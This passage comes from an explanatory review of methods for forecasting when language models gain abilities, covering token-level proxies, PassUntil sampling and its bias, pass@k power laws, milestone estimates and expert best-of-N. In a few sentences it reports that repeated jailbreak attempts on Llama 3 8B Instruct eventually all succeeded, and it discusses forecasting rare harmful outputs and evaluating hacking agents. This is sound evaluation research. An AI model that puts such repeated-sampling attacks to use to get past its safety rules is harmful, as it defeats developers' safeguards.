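| All 80 combined | 0.81 | Yes, to set 80 weights |

The 0.81 came from a linear RankSVM, which is fitted to pairs of models whose order is known. It sets the 80 weights so that the better model in each pair tends to get the higher score. The correlation held up fairly well, at 0.74, with three benchmarks left out and half of the models used for fitting. With only one benchmark available for fitting, the correlation for the combination of three measures fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models were used.

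The 0.81 therefore applies to a forecaster who already has scores on four related benchmarks for about 11 of the 18 models in the final ranking. A model that does well on four reasoning benchmarks will probably do well on a fifth, so the fitted score could benefit from picking up features of the models that did well. The comparison doesn't include the obvious check of ranking those models by their average score on the four known benchmarks. A forecaster who has to rely on one measure should expect something closer to 0.54. Even with the scores of all models on all six benchmarks, the best single measure reached only 0.62.

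Expert text alone does not account for the improvement either. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the plain loss along the expert solutions had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.52 for the loss on general text. This is probably because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few very improbable tokens can dominate the average, and because families of models differ in how sharply they concentrate their probabilities. Top-k accuracy counts every token outside the top k as the same miss, however improbable the token is.

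This may also explain much of rBridge's poor result, since rBridge is a weighted loss. Koh and colleagues compared models from the same training recipe after different amounts of data, where a lower loss usually means a better model. Patel and colleagues compared models from several developers after different kinds of later training. They also used solutions from newer reasoning models, and Koh and colleagues had not tested rBridge with long reasoning of that kind. The 0.33 is good evidence against using rBridge to compare unrelated models, but it is little evidence about the use rBridge was designed for.

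Ranking models perfectly isn't enough to predict when one will reach a given score on the task. A proxy could have a rank correlation of 1 with task scores of 1%, 2% and 4%, or with scores of 20%, 40% and 80%. If a model must score 50% to be usable, the ranking can't show whether any of the models has reached that score.

### Rare and uncertain tokens

When Patel and colleagues let the procedure pick a single measure, it selected top-1 accuracy with inverse-frequency weights 32% of the time, more than twice as often as any other. They explain that almost every model predicts common tokens such as punctuation and articles well, so those tokens add nothing to a comparison. Models differ on rare tokens, such as a variable name in code, a technical term or the key number in a calculation.

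The weights may matter less here than expected from the explanation. If frequency means a token's share of all tokens, commas that make up 4% of the text get a weight of 0.96, and a word that appears once gets almost 1. The score is then close to plain top-1 accuracy, the second most frequent choice at 16%.

The evidence for using uncertain tokens is clearer. Among combinations of three measures, the most frequent component was entropy weighted by entropy, which depends mostly on the tokens where the model is uncertain. The paper describes these tokens as the points where a solution can branch, and cites earlier work in which such tokens accounted for most of what models learned from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. A model that is uncertain at the branch points and confident elsewhere may have learned the structure of a solution before it can produce one.

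### Ranking training data with tiny models

The same measures can help a developer choose between training datasets. Patel and colleagues tested this with DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether measurements of models with 4 to 90 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset would produce the model with 1 billion parameters that did better on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

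The best measure, top-5 accuracy with frequency weights, got more than 85% of the pairs right with about 1/100,000 of the computation needed to train a full-size model. Small models' benchmark scores needed more than a tenth of the full-size model's training computation to do as well. The measure also beat rBridge at almost every amount of computation, but the researchers used their own version of rBridge, with solutions from Llama-3.3-70B instead of GPT-4o. Koh and colleagues had reported 80.8% for rBridge on the same 25 datasets, with two benchmarks instead of ten.

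The paper describes no separate data for choosing this measure, so 85% appears to be the result of the best of 80 measures, picked using the test itself. A measure chosen in advance might do worse. The winning weights favour common tokens, while the weights that best ranked large models most often favoured rare ones. Models with a few million parameters probably differ mainly in how well they have learned common words. A forecaster can't assume the best measure at one size will be the best at another.

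### Forecasting a later point in training

The test closest to forecasting used checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, Patel and colleagues fitted a curve predicting accuracy from one of the 80 measures, using checkpoints up to step 80,000. They used these curves to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The predictions missed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 points for curves based on general-text loss and 5.5 for curves based on the number of training steps.

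The errors behind these averages varied widely between benchmarks. The token-level measure gave the best prediction on five of the ten. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, its prediction was off by 0.3 points, while the other two were off by more than 9. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its prediction was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from training steps was almost exact.

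The measure also had an advantage that a real forecast would lack, because the researchers appear to have taken its value at step 1.4 million from the finished model. A curve from the measure to accuracy can't predict accuracy at that step without this value. The number of training steps, by contrast, is known before training starts.

A separate experiment extrapolated the measures themselves on the six hard benchmarks from the ranking test. Curves fitted up to step 350,000 predicted the values at step 1.3 million with an average error of 3% of the range the measure covered during training. For each benchmark, the researchers used the measure that had been easiest to extrapolate over the early checkpoints, which was not necessarily the one most closely related to accuracy. They did not use the extrapolated values to forecast accuracy on a hard benchmark, which the paper lists as a limitation.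 All the checkpoints came from models of one size, so the experiments don't show whether curves fitted to a small model would predict the values for a larger one.

### Where the expert solutions come from

Patel and colleagues used AI models as the experts in all of these ranking and forecasting tests. To imitate imperfect experts, they kept solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Koh and colleagues found little benefit from removing wrong solutions, and no meaningful difference when they replaced GPT-4o as the expert with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method therefore seems to tolerate some errors and a change of expert, at least among strong models.

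Similarity between the expert and the tested models could be a bigger problem. Half of the 18 models in the ranking test derive from Qwen3 models, and one of the three experts was Qwen3-Next-80B. A model may predict an expert's next token well because the two were trained on similar data or share a style, even if it is no better at solving the task.

For a task that no AI model can do, people would have to write the solutions. Patel and colleagues suggest that specialists could do this with help from AI, but did not test it. The form of the solutions would probably matter. Benchmark reference answers are often only a few words long, and when Koh and colleagues replaced such answers with GPT-4o's full reasoning, a small model's loss fell by about 75% on average over five benchmarks. On benchmarks whose reference answers had a high loss, progress was at least as noisy as accuracy. A forecaster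 who pays specialists for solutions should therefore ask them to write out every step in ordinary prose.

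## Estimating tiny pass rates by repeated sampling

If a program can check the answers, a forecaster can have the small model try each question thousands of times and count the passes, instead of converting likelihoods into pass rates. This is slow, and choosing the number of attempts is hard because it depends on the pass rate being estimated. A hundred attempts are plenty for a question that the model passes one time in five, but they will almost certainly produce no passes if the rate is one in 50,000.

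### How PassUntil works

PassUntil, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, lets the number of attempts depend on the question:

1. The model writes an answer, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a program checks it immediately.
2. Sampling stops once r answers have passed. In practice r is 1 or 2.
3. The program records K, the total number of attempts, and estimates the pass rate as r/K.
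4. If K reaches a cap, sampling stops anyway. The cap was 10,000 attempts per question on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and 100,000 on the other tasks.
5. The average over all questions is the model's score.

Let p be the pass rate and m the average number of attempts needed for one pass. The model always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start over, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. Getting r passes therefore takes r/p attempts on average. With r = 2, a question with a 20% pass rate takes 10 attempts, and one with a 0.01% pass rate takes 20,000.

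If no sample passes before the cap, the result is an upper limit on the pass rate. For a pass rate p, the chance of 100,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003%, so the pass rate is below about 0.003% at 95% confidence. With HumanEval's lower cap, the limit is 0.03%.

### Why r/K comes out too high

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed K most probable. But it is too high on average, and the error is large for small pass rates.

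With r = 1, the first pass comes on attempt k with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), and the estimate is then 1/k. The average estimate is

p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.01%, the average estimate is 9.2 times the true rate. The excess comes from rare early passes. A model with this pass rate succeeds on its first attempt on an average of one question in 10,000, but the estimate is then 100%, so this case alone adds 0.01 percentage points to the average. Most single estimates are much closer to the true rate. The median first pass comes at about attempt 6,900, which gives an estimate of 0.014%.

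With r = 2, the estimate averages about twice the true rate. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased, but it is always zero when r = 1, so it needs at least two passes. The table compares the options for a question with a true pass rate of 0.01%.

| Estimate | Average result | Typical spread (standard deviation) | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/K, r = 1 | 0.092% | 1.3% | 10,000 |
| r/K, r = 2 | 0.020% | 0.05% | 20,000 |
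| (r − 1)/(K − 1), r = 2 | 0.010% | 0.03% | 20,000 |
| (r − 1)/(K − 1), r = 10 | 0.010% | 0.004% | 100,000 |

Averaging over many questions reduces the spread but leaves the bias in place.

The bias would be hard to notice in a forecast. With r = 1, true rates of 0.001% and 10% would be estimated on average as 0.012% and 26%. On the scale that Hu and colleagues use for extrapolation, which the next part explains, the bias keeps a straight line almost straight but makes it about 18% steeper. The forecast would then agree with the next model's r/K score, but both would be too high, which would mislead anyone comparing the forecast with a threshold for usability.

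The bias may not have affected the published HumanEval results, though. Hu and colleagues list the pass rates of six models on two HumanEval problems, and every rate is a whole multiple of 1/1,600. One is 0.796875, which r/K can't equal when r is 1 or 2. The rates look like passes out of a fixed 1,600 attempts, and a pass rate from a fixed number of attempts is unbiased. The estimates for tasks with the cap of 100,000 may still be biased.

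### A scaling law for pass rates

To make a forecast, Hu and colleagues needed a curve for pass rate against model size. They derived one from the law for pretraining loss, L = cN^(−α) + L₀, using four assumptions:

- One correct answer is far more probable than the others, so the pass rate is roughly the probability of that answer.
- The loss on each of its tokens follows the law, with its own constants.
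- L₀ is zero for these tokens, because a good enough model would be sure of them.
- The exponent α is the same for every token.

The probability of token i is then exp(−cᵢN^(−α)). Multiplying over the tokens adds up the exponents, so

P = exp(−cN^(−α)), where c = c₁ + c₂ + …

Taking the logarithm twice gives

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

Under this law, ln(−ln p) is a straight line in ln N with slope −α, where p is the pass rate and N is the number of parameters. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has a pass rate of 0.01% and α is 0.3. The law then gives 1% at 1 billion parameters, 10% at 10 billion, 31% at 100 billion and 56% at 1 trillion. On an ordinary chart, the ability would seem to appear suddenly somewhere above a billion parameters.

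The assumptions are rough. For example, a programming problem has many correct solutions, and they needn't all become more probable at the same rate. So the case for the law depends on whether measured pass rates fall on a line.

### Forecasting the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on code alone and the other on code and general text. The models had 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, had the same proportions at every size, and were trained on up to 20 tokens of text per parameter. They fitted the law to the six smaller models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the pass rate of the largest.

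Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-Bench tasks. Date Understanding consists of questions that require reasoning about dates, and in Emoji Movie the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes. They first removed nine films with common words as titles, such as "It", because a model could produce the title by accident. They also removed three date questions whose answers were already in the text. A few questions like these make little difference to a normal test score, but at pass rates of 0.01% a handful of lucky answers could make up most of the score.

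Each forecast was made in two ways. The whole-set fit averages the pass rates over all questions and draws one line through the averages. The per-question fit draws a separate line for each question and averages the forecasts. Pass rates can rise at very different speeds on different questions. Between 0.03 and 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on one HumanEval question rose from 0.4% to 80%, while on another it stayed at zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. The average pass rate mostly reflects the easy questions, so the whole-set fit misses the hard ones that a larger model will start to solve.

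Some hard questions had too few passes to fit a line. For these, the researchers forecast the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a pass rate using a relation they had measured on easier questions. The conversion factor was almost the same for both series on HumanEval (0.22 and 0.23), but it was 0.43 on Emoji Movie and 0.96 on Date Understanding, so it has to be measured separately for each task.

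| Task | Training data | Measured pass rate | Whole-set forecast (error) | Per-question forecast (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21%) | 4.402% (+3%) |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9%) | 0.352% (+2%) |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (−9%) | 0.311% (+19%) |

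The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, which is a real result but involved some luck. If the model made 1,600 attempts at each of the 164 problems, chance alone would typically move the measured score by up to 0.8% of its value, so even a perfect forecast would usually miss by more than 0.05%. Over the four forecasts, the per-question fit missed by 6% on average and the whole-set fit by 12%, though the simpler whole-set fit did better on Emoji Movie.

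These forecasts are good over a short distance. The largest model tested had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, and about 2.5 times the training computation. The highest pass rate in the experiment was 6%, which is too low for most uses. The experiment is good evidence that tiny pass rates rise along a regular curve, but weaker evidence that the curve would predict when a much larger model becomes reliable. Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test models with 10 billion or more parameters.

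### Tasks that improve faster than the law

The same researchers then measured their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks called unnatural in-context learning. Each prompt gives the model four examples of an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and asks it to apply the rule to a new case. They used 20 questions per task and capped attempts at 100,000.

On five of the eight tasks, the plot of ln(−ln P) against ln N bent downwards, so the pass rate grew faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest one or two models had no passes at all, which left too few points to judge the shape. Zero passes on 20 questions with 100,000 attempts each puts the average pass rate below about 0.00015%, so even this much sampling couldn't measure the smallest models' pass rates.

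A forecaster who fits a line to such a task will underestimate the pass rate of larger models. In the earlier example, α was 0.3 and the law gave a pass rate of 10% at 10 billion parameters. If α rose to 0.5 once models passed 1 billion parameters, the true rate would be 23%.

One suggested cause of jumps is that a task needs several steps, but the researchers prove that this would bend the curve the other way if each step follows the law. They propose instead that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation, and that any one of them can solve the task. If circuit i follows the law with constants cᵢ and αᵢ, and the model does as well as its best circuit, then

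ln(−ln P) = the smallest of (ln cᵢ − αᵢ ln N)

If each circuit has its own straight line, the smallest of them at each model size forms a curve that bends downwards wherever one circuit overtakes another. For instance, a small model might mostly copy the surface pattern of the examples, while a circuit that works out the rule starts far behind but improves faster as the model grows. The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later.

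A smoothed version with two circuits fitted the measurements better than a straight line. This is weak support, because the two-circuit version has four adjustable constants, compared with two for the line, and each curve has at most seven points. Hu and colleagues call their check superficial and say that they only fitted curves to these tasks, without forecasting any. More generally, they note that if a stronger circuit takes over in larger models, no curve fitted to the early part of the improvement will predict it.

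### Tasks that a model can pass by guessing

On multiple-choice questions, K mostly depends on lucky guesses. Thousands of attempts would measure the model's probability for the correct option precisely, but a single run gives that probability directly. Neither method can distinguish knowing the answer from a habit of choosing "B".

The same problem affects free-response questions with few possible answers. On AIME problems, random guesses pass about 0.1% of the time. If skill raised the pass rate to 0.11%, a forecaster would need over 400,000 attempts to detect the difference. The forecaster would also need to know the guess rate precisely, and it won't be exactly 0.1% because models guess some numbers more often than others.

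Taking a very large number of samples works best when a model can almost never pass by luck, as with programs that must pass many tests or proofs that software checks line by line. On other tasks, someone should read a sample of the passing answers, since a model can reach the correct final number through wrong reasoning.

### More attempts or a better model

Other researchers have used repeated sampling to find out how much one model can do if it gets many tries. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a question with pass rate p,

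pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its questions. At p = 0.01%, one attempt almost always fails, but 10,000 attempts contain a success 63% of the time.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem from a range of open models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share of problems that Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On 128 problems from MATH, Pythia-160M's share rose from 0.27% to 57%. The MATH checker compared only final answers, so some of those successes were probably lucky guesses. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

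Pythia-160M's chance of solving each problem was the same on every attempt, and extra attempts only made at least one success more likely. A larger or better-trained model has a higher chance of success on each attempt. A forecaster needs to decide whether to predict the pass rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in many attempts. If users will try once and trust the answer, pass@10,000 is a poor measure of how useful the model is. If they can easily retry and reliably recognise a success, pass@k may be the right target metric.

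Identifying a correct answer among many attempts is often harder than generating one. With Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When Brown, Juravsky and colleagues picked one final answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

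They also found that when they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. On those tasks, a better model's pass rate on its first attempt roughly matched a weaker model's pass rate over some larger number of attempts. A small model's pass@k may therefore give an early view of which problems a larger one will solve. Estimating how much larger the model must be requires comparing several sizes, as in PassUntil, because one model's attempts don't measure the effect of size.

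### Predicting pass@k from few attempts

Running 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so several researchers have tried to predict pass@k from far fewer attempts. Average pass@k over a benchmark often follows a power law, −ln(pass@k) ≈ ak^(−b), where a and b are constants. This is odd because the chance of failing every attempt on a single problem falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law.

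Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the power law by how difficulty varies between problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with pass rates well above 1/k, and most of the unsolved ones have pass rates below that. The next improvement therefore depends on how many problems have pass rates just under 1/k. The researchers proved that the average follows the power law only if the number of problems with tiny pass rates also follows a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains a similar derivation. The explanation also fits an exception, in which attempts to make Llama 3 8B Instruct break its safety rules succeeded faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average down.

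*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why fitting a line to the early part of the pass@k curve works badly. The scores at different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the power law may hold only at larger k than were tested. Some of these fits predicted pass rates above 100%.

Their method instead assumes that the problems' pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants. They choose the constants that best explain the number of passes on each problem, then calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest passes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts, because more attempts at an easy problem add almost nothing to a prediction about large k.

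In a simulation with 64 problems, 256 attempts in total and a forecast for k = 1,000, the method's average squared error was 0.000006, compared with 0.000017 when every problem got the same number of attempts. On real data from programming, mathematics and attempts to break safety rules, the method's predictions were also the closest to scores measured with 10,000 attempts per problem.

The method has trouble telling a very hard problem from an impossible one. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark where half the problems had a pass rate of 30% and half had a pass rate of zero, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. With an equal number of attempts per problem, the forecast was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrected it with a much smaller budget. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, which rules out systems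 that learn from their failed tries. The researchers could not check pass rates below 0.01%. The most important limitation for forecasting larger models is that each fitted curve describes only one model, so a new model needs its own.

### Rare behaviours in a finished model

Developers also want to know whether a model that did nothing harmful in a small test will do something harmful among the billions of requests it receives after release. This again requires estimating small probabilities, but the quantity that grows is the number of requests.

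Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p of a harmful response to each test request and converted it to the score −ln(−ln p), which is the scale of the PassUntil law with the sign reversed. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

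When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They warn that a line through ten points depends heavily on which requests are in the test. They also assume that users' requests resemble the test requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast that used 30% of 7,725 requests to estimate the risk and the other 70% to check the estimate.

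Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure with any realistic number of samples. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each one less weight to correct for the search. If the search makes an output 1,000 times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. On small models, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In both papers, the rare event is a model ranking one particular token first. Writing a program that passes its tests is a much more complicated event, so these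 methods can't yet replace sampling on ordinary tasks.

### What a tiny pass rate costs

The practical meaning of a 0.01% pass rate depends on the price of an attempt. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one example, a model solved a challenge about a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt, so a success cost about $224. It solved a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each. Despite the higher pass rate, a success on that challenge cost about $965, over four times as much.

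A cheap model given several attempts can also solve more tasks for less money than a better model given one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each of 300 software issues and counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed its tests. At 2024 prices, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt per issue, solved 26.7% for $51.

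Cost per success also avoids the bias of r/K. The average of K is exactly r/p, so K/r is an unbiased estimate of attempts per success, even with r = 1. A forecaster can track cost per success from one model to the next while the ordinary score stays at zero. Falling prices will lower the cost even if the pass rate doesn't change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs.

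For a task that a model never solves, Irregular recommends stating how much money the evaluators spent before stopping. After n failed attempts, the pass rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a success costs at least a third of the money already spent. An evaluator who stops after $10,000 can say that a success probably costs more than $3,300, while one who stops after $2 can only rule out costs below about 67 cents. Neither figure applies to an attacker who has better tools than the evaluator, or to one who has to succeed on the first attempt because a failure would alert the target.

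## Partial credit, milestones and hints on tasks no model finishes

Repeated sampling gets expensive when one attempt takes hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs simulated attacks on company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full-length attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. If the pass rate were 0.01%, an evaluator would have to spend about $850,000 to expect one success.

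Failed attempts at a long task still contain information, because one agent may fail at the first step and another at the last. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. To use this information, evaluators measure how much of the task the agent completed, estimate a pass rate for each stage and multiply the rates together, or measure how much help the agent needs to reach the end.

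### Counting steps and rubric points

To count steps, a task's designers list intermediate states that someone can check, and the score is the share the agent reached. Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, divides challenges into subtasks, which are questions with short answers that a program can check. An evaluator can give the agent only the final goal or ask it the questions in order. Asking the questions is a form of hint because it gives the agent a plan. It produces two scores, the share of questions answered correctly and whether the agent reached the final goal with that guidance.

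Other benchmarks use a rubric, a list of requirements that each earn points. PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, arranges its requirements in a tree. A grader marks each requirement at the bottom as pass or fail, and the score of each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it.

The weights can change an agent's score a lot. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the requirements for writing the code, 30% of those for running the experiments and none of those for matching the paper's results. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, its score is 50%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, it is 23%. A rise in the score from one model to the next may come entirely from the easier requirements.

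*MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark in which agents explore the game Minecraft, checks its step counts against human judgement. People watched Claude Opus 4.6 play and rated its performance on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when the program recorded every milestone as complete, and below 3 when it recorded none. The ratings agree with the program at these two extremes, but the comparison doesn't test the scores in between, which are the ones a forecaster would plot.

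### Multiplying milestone pass rates

A step count isn't a probability. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to get one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into n ordered milestones, starts the agent at the beginning of each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and estimates

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

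where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing milestone 2 after passing milestone 1. Phuong and colleagues combine the rates with a Bayesian calculation, but this product is the core of it. The method assumes that the agent can finish only by completing every milestone in the given order.

Suppose a task has four milestones, and 100 runs at each give pass rates of 50%, 20%, 10% and 30%. The estimated pass rate for the whole task is their product, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. With 100 runs of the whole task instead, the evaluator would see no successes 74% of the time. Only about one of those runs would reach the fourth milestone, so they would provide almost no information about it. The standard deviation is about 0.12 percentage points for the milestone estimate and 0.55 points for the estimate from full runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale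 and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the assumption holds, the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than an estimate from the same number of full runs.

Evaluators also have to choose the state in which each stage begins. Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person, while Højmark and colleagues picked at random from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone. The choice matters if two stages depend on the same thing. Suppose both milestones of a task need only the same insight, and the agent has it in 10% of runs. Any run that passes the first milestone will then pass the second, so the true pass rate is 10%. If the second stage starts from a person's files, the agent needs the insight again and passes 10% of the time, so multiplying the two pass rates gives 1%.

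The method still gives an upper limit when an agent fails every run at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses such a case from Phuong and colleagues' tests. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 runs, ten at each of a task's four milestones. Phuong and colleagues assumed beforehand that every pass rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at each milestone, and reported with 97.5% credibility that the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. By the same kind of calculation, 40 failures at the whole task would lower the limit only to 8.6%. The 1 in 2,700 limit therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent must pass all four milestones and that the four pass rates are unrelated.

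The limit also applies to a single run. If the agent can retry, its chance of finishing depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose each of four milestones has a 10% pass rate, so an uninterrupted run succeeds 0.01% of the time. If the agent has 20 tries in total, each at one milestone, it will finish 0.15% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start, and 13% of the time if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

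Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the record of 40 failures to calculate how many tries an agent could have while its chance of finishing stayed below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They got 185 tries if each failure erases all progress and 10 if failures erase none. An attacker who has broken into one machine, for example, may well keep access to it after failing to reach the next. Both calculations assume that the agent's pass rates in real use are no higher than in the test. A forecaster therefore has to specify in the target metric how many tries the agent gets and whether it keeps its progress.

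### Counting an expert's help in bits

Milestones that the agent never passes give a product of zero. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, which measures how much help an agent needs:

1. At each step, the model writes N possible next messages.
2. A program sorts them by the probability the model gave them, with the most probable first.
3. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Its position is the index i.
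4. The agent continues from that message, and the step costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

The formula comes from information theory, in which specifying an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Phuong and colleagues assigned index i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over all possible indices, and they shrink slowly enough to leave some chance for messages far down the list. Index 1 costs 1 bit, index 2 costs 2.6 and index 3 costs 3.6. After a run with k steps, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is 2 to the power of minus the total bits, or

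P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If the expert picks indices 1, 1, 3 and 2 in a four-step task, the total is 8.2 bits and the estimate is 1/288, or 0.35%.

Each choice the expert makes adds at least 1 bit to the total. If an agent never fails a ten-step task, the expert picks its first message at every step and the total is 10 bits. The estimated pass rate is then 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, although the true rate is 100%.

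### Both methods on ten tasks with known pass rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on tasks that an agent could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with measured pass rates. They adapted four of their ten tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. All ten involve steps that depend on earlier results, such as writing a script and using its output in the next calculation. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

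They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, they used three runs per task, with 16 messages to choose from at each step.

The full runs were graded in two ways. A run passed strict grading only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in the prescribed order, and then the correct final answer. Outcome grading counted only the final answer.

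| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Measured, strict grading | Measured, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change and rerun a script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Running time from Earth to the Moon | 2 | 18% | 20% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
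| Scavenger hunt through files | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under strict grading, with only one measured rate falling outside its 97.5% interval. On the script task, the interval's upper limit was 0.3%, but the measured rate was 1%, or one success in 100 runs. The miss may be luck, because an agent with a true pass rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

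Under outcome grading, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Two of these misses were small, including the Collatz task, where the upper limit was 75.3% and the measured rate was 76%. Others were very large, such as 39% against a measured 79% on the scavenger hunt.

The experiment mostly covers tasks the agents could already do. On nine of the ten, the pass rate was at least 20% even under strict grading. A forecaster needs the method for much lower pass rates, where it is hard to check and where an error in the estimate for one milestone would carry through to the product.

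Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates bore little relation to the measured rates. It gave 0.4% for the doubling task, on which the agent succeeded 96% of the time, and 0.8% for the script task, on which the agent succeeded 3% of the time. Eight steps at index 1 would give 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues also left out runs that failed even with the expert's help, which can only have raised the estimates.

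### Why the estimates come out too low

The milestone method counts only one route to the answer. If an agent succeeds by the prescribed route in 10% of runs and by other routes in another 15%, its pass rate is 25%, but the method will estimate 10% however many runs the evaluator does. Højmark and colleagues expect this error to grow with the complexity of the task. For example, a programmer can often fix several bugs in a large codebase in any order, and a fixed list of milestones would leave out most of the valid orders.

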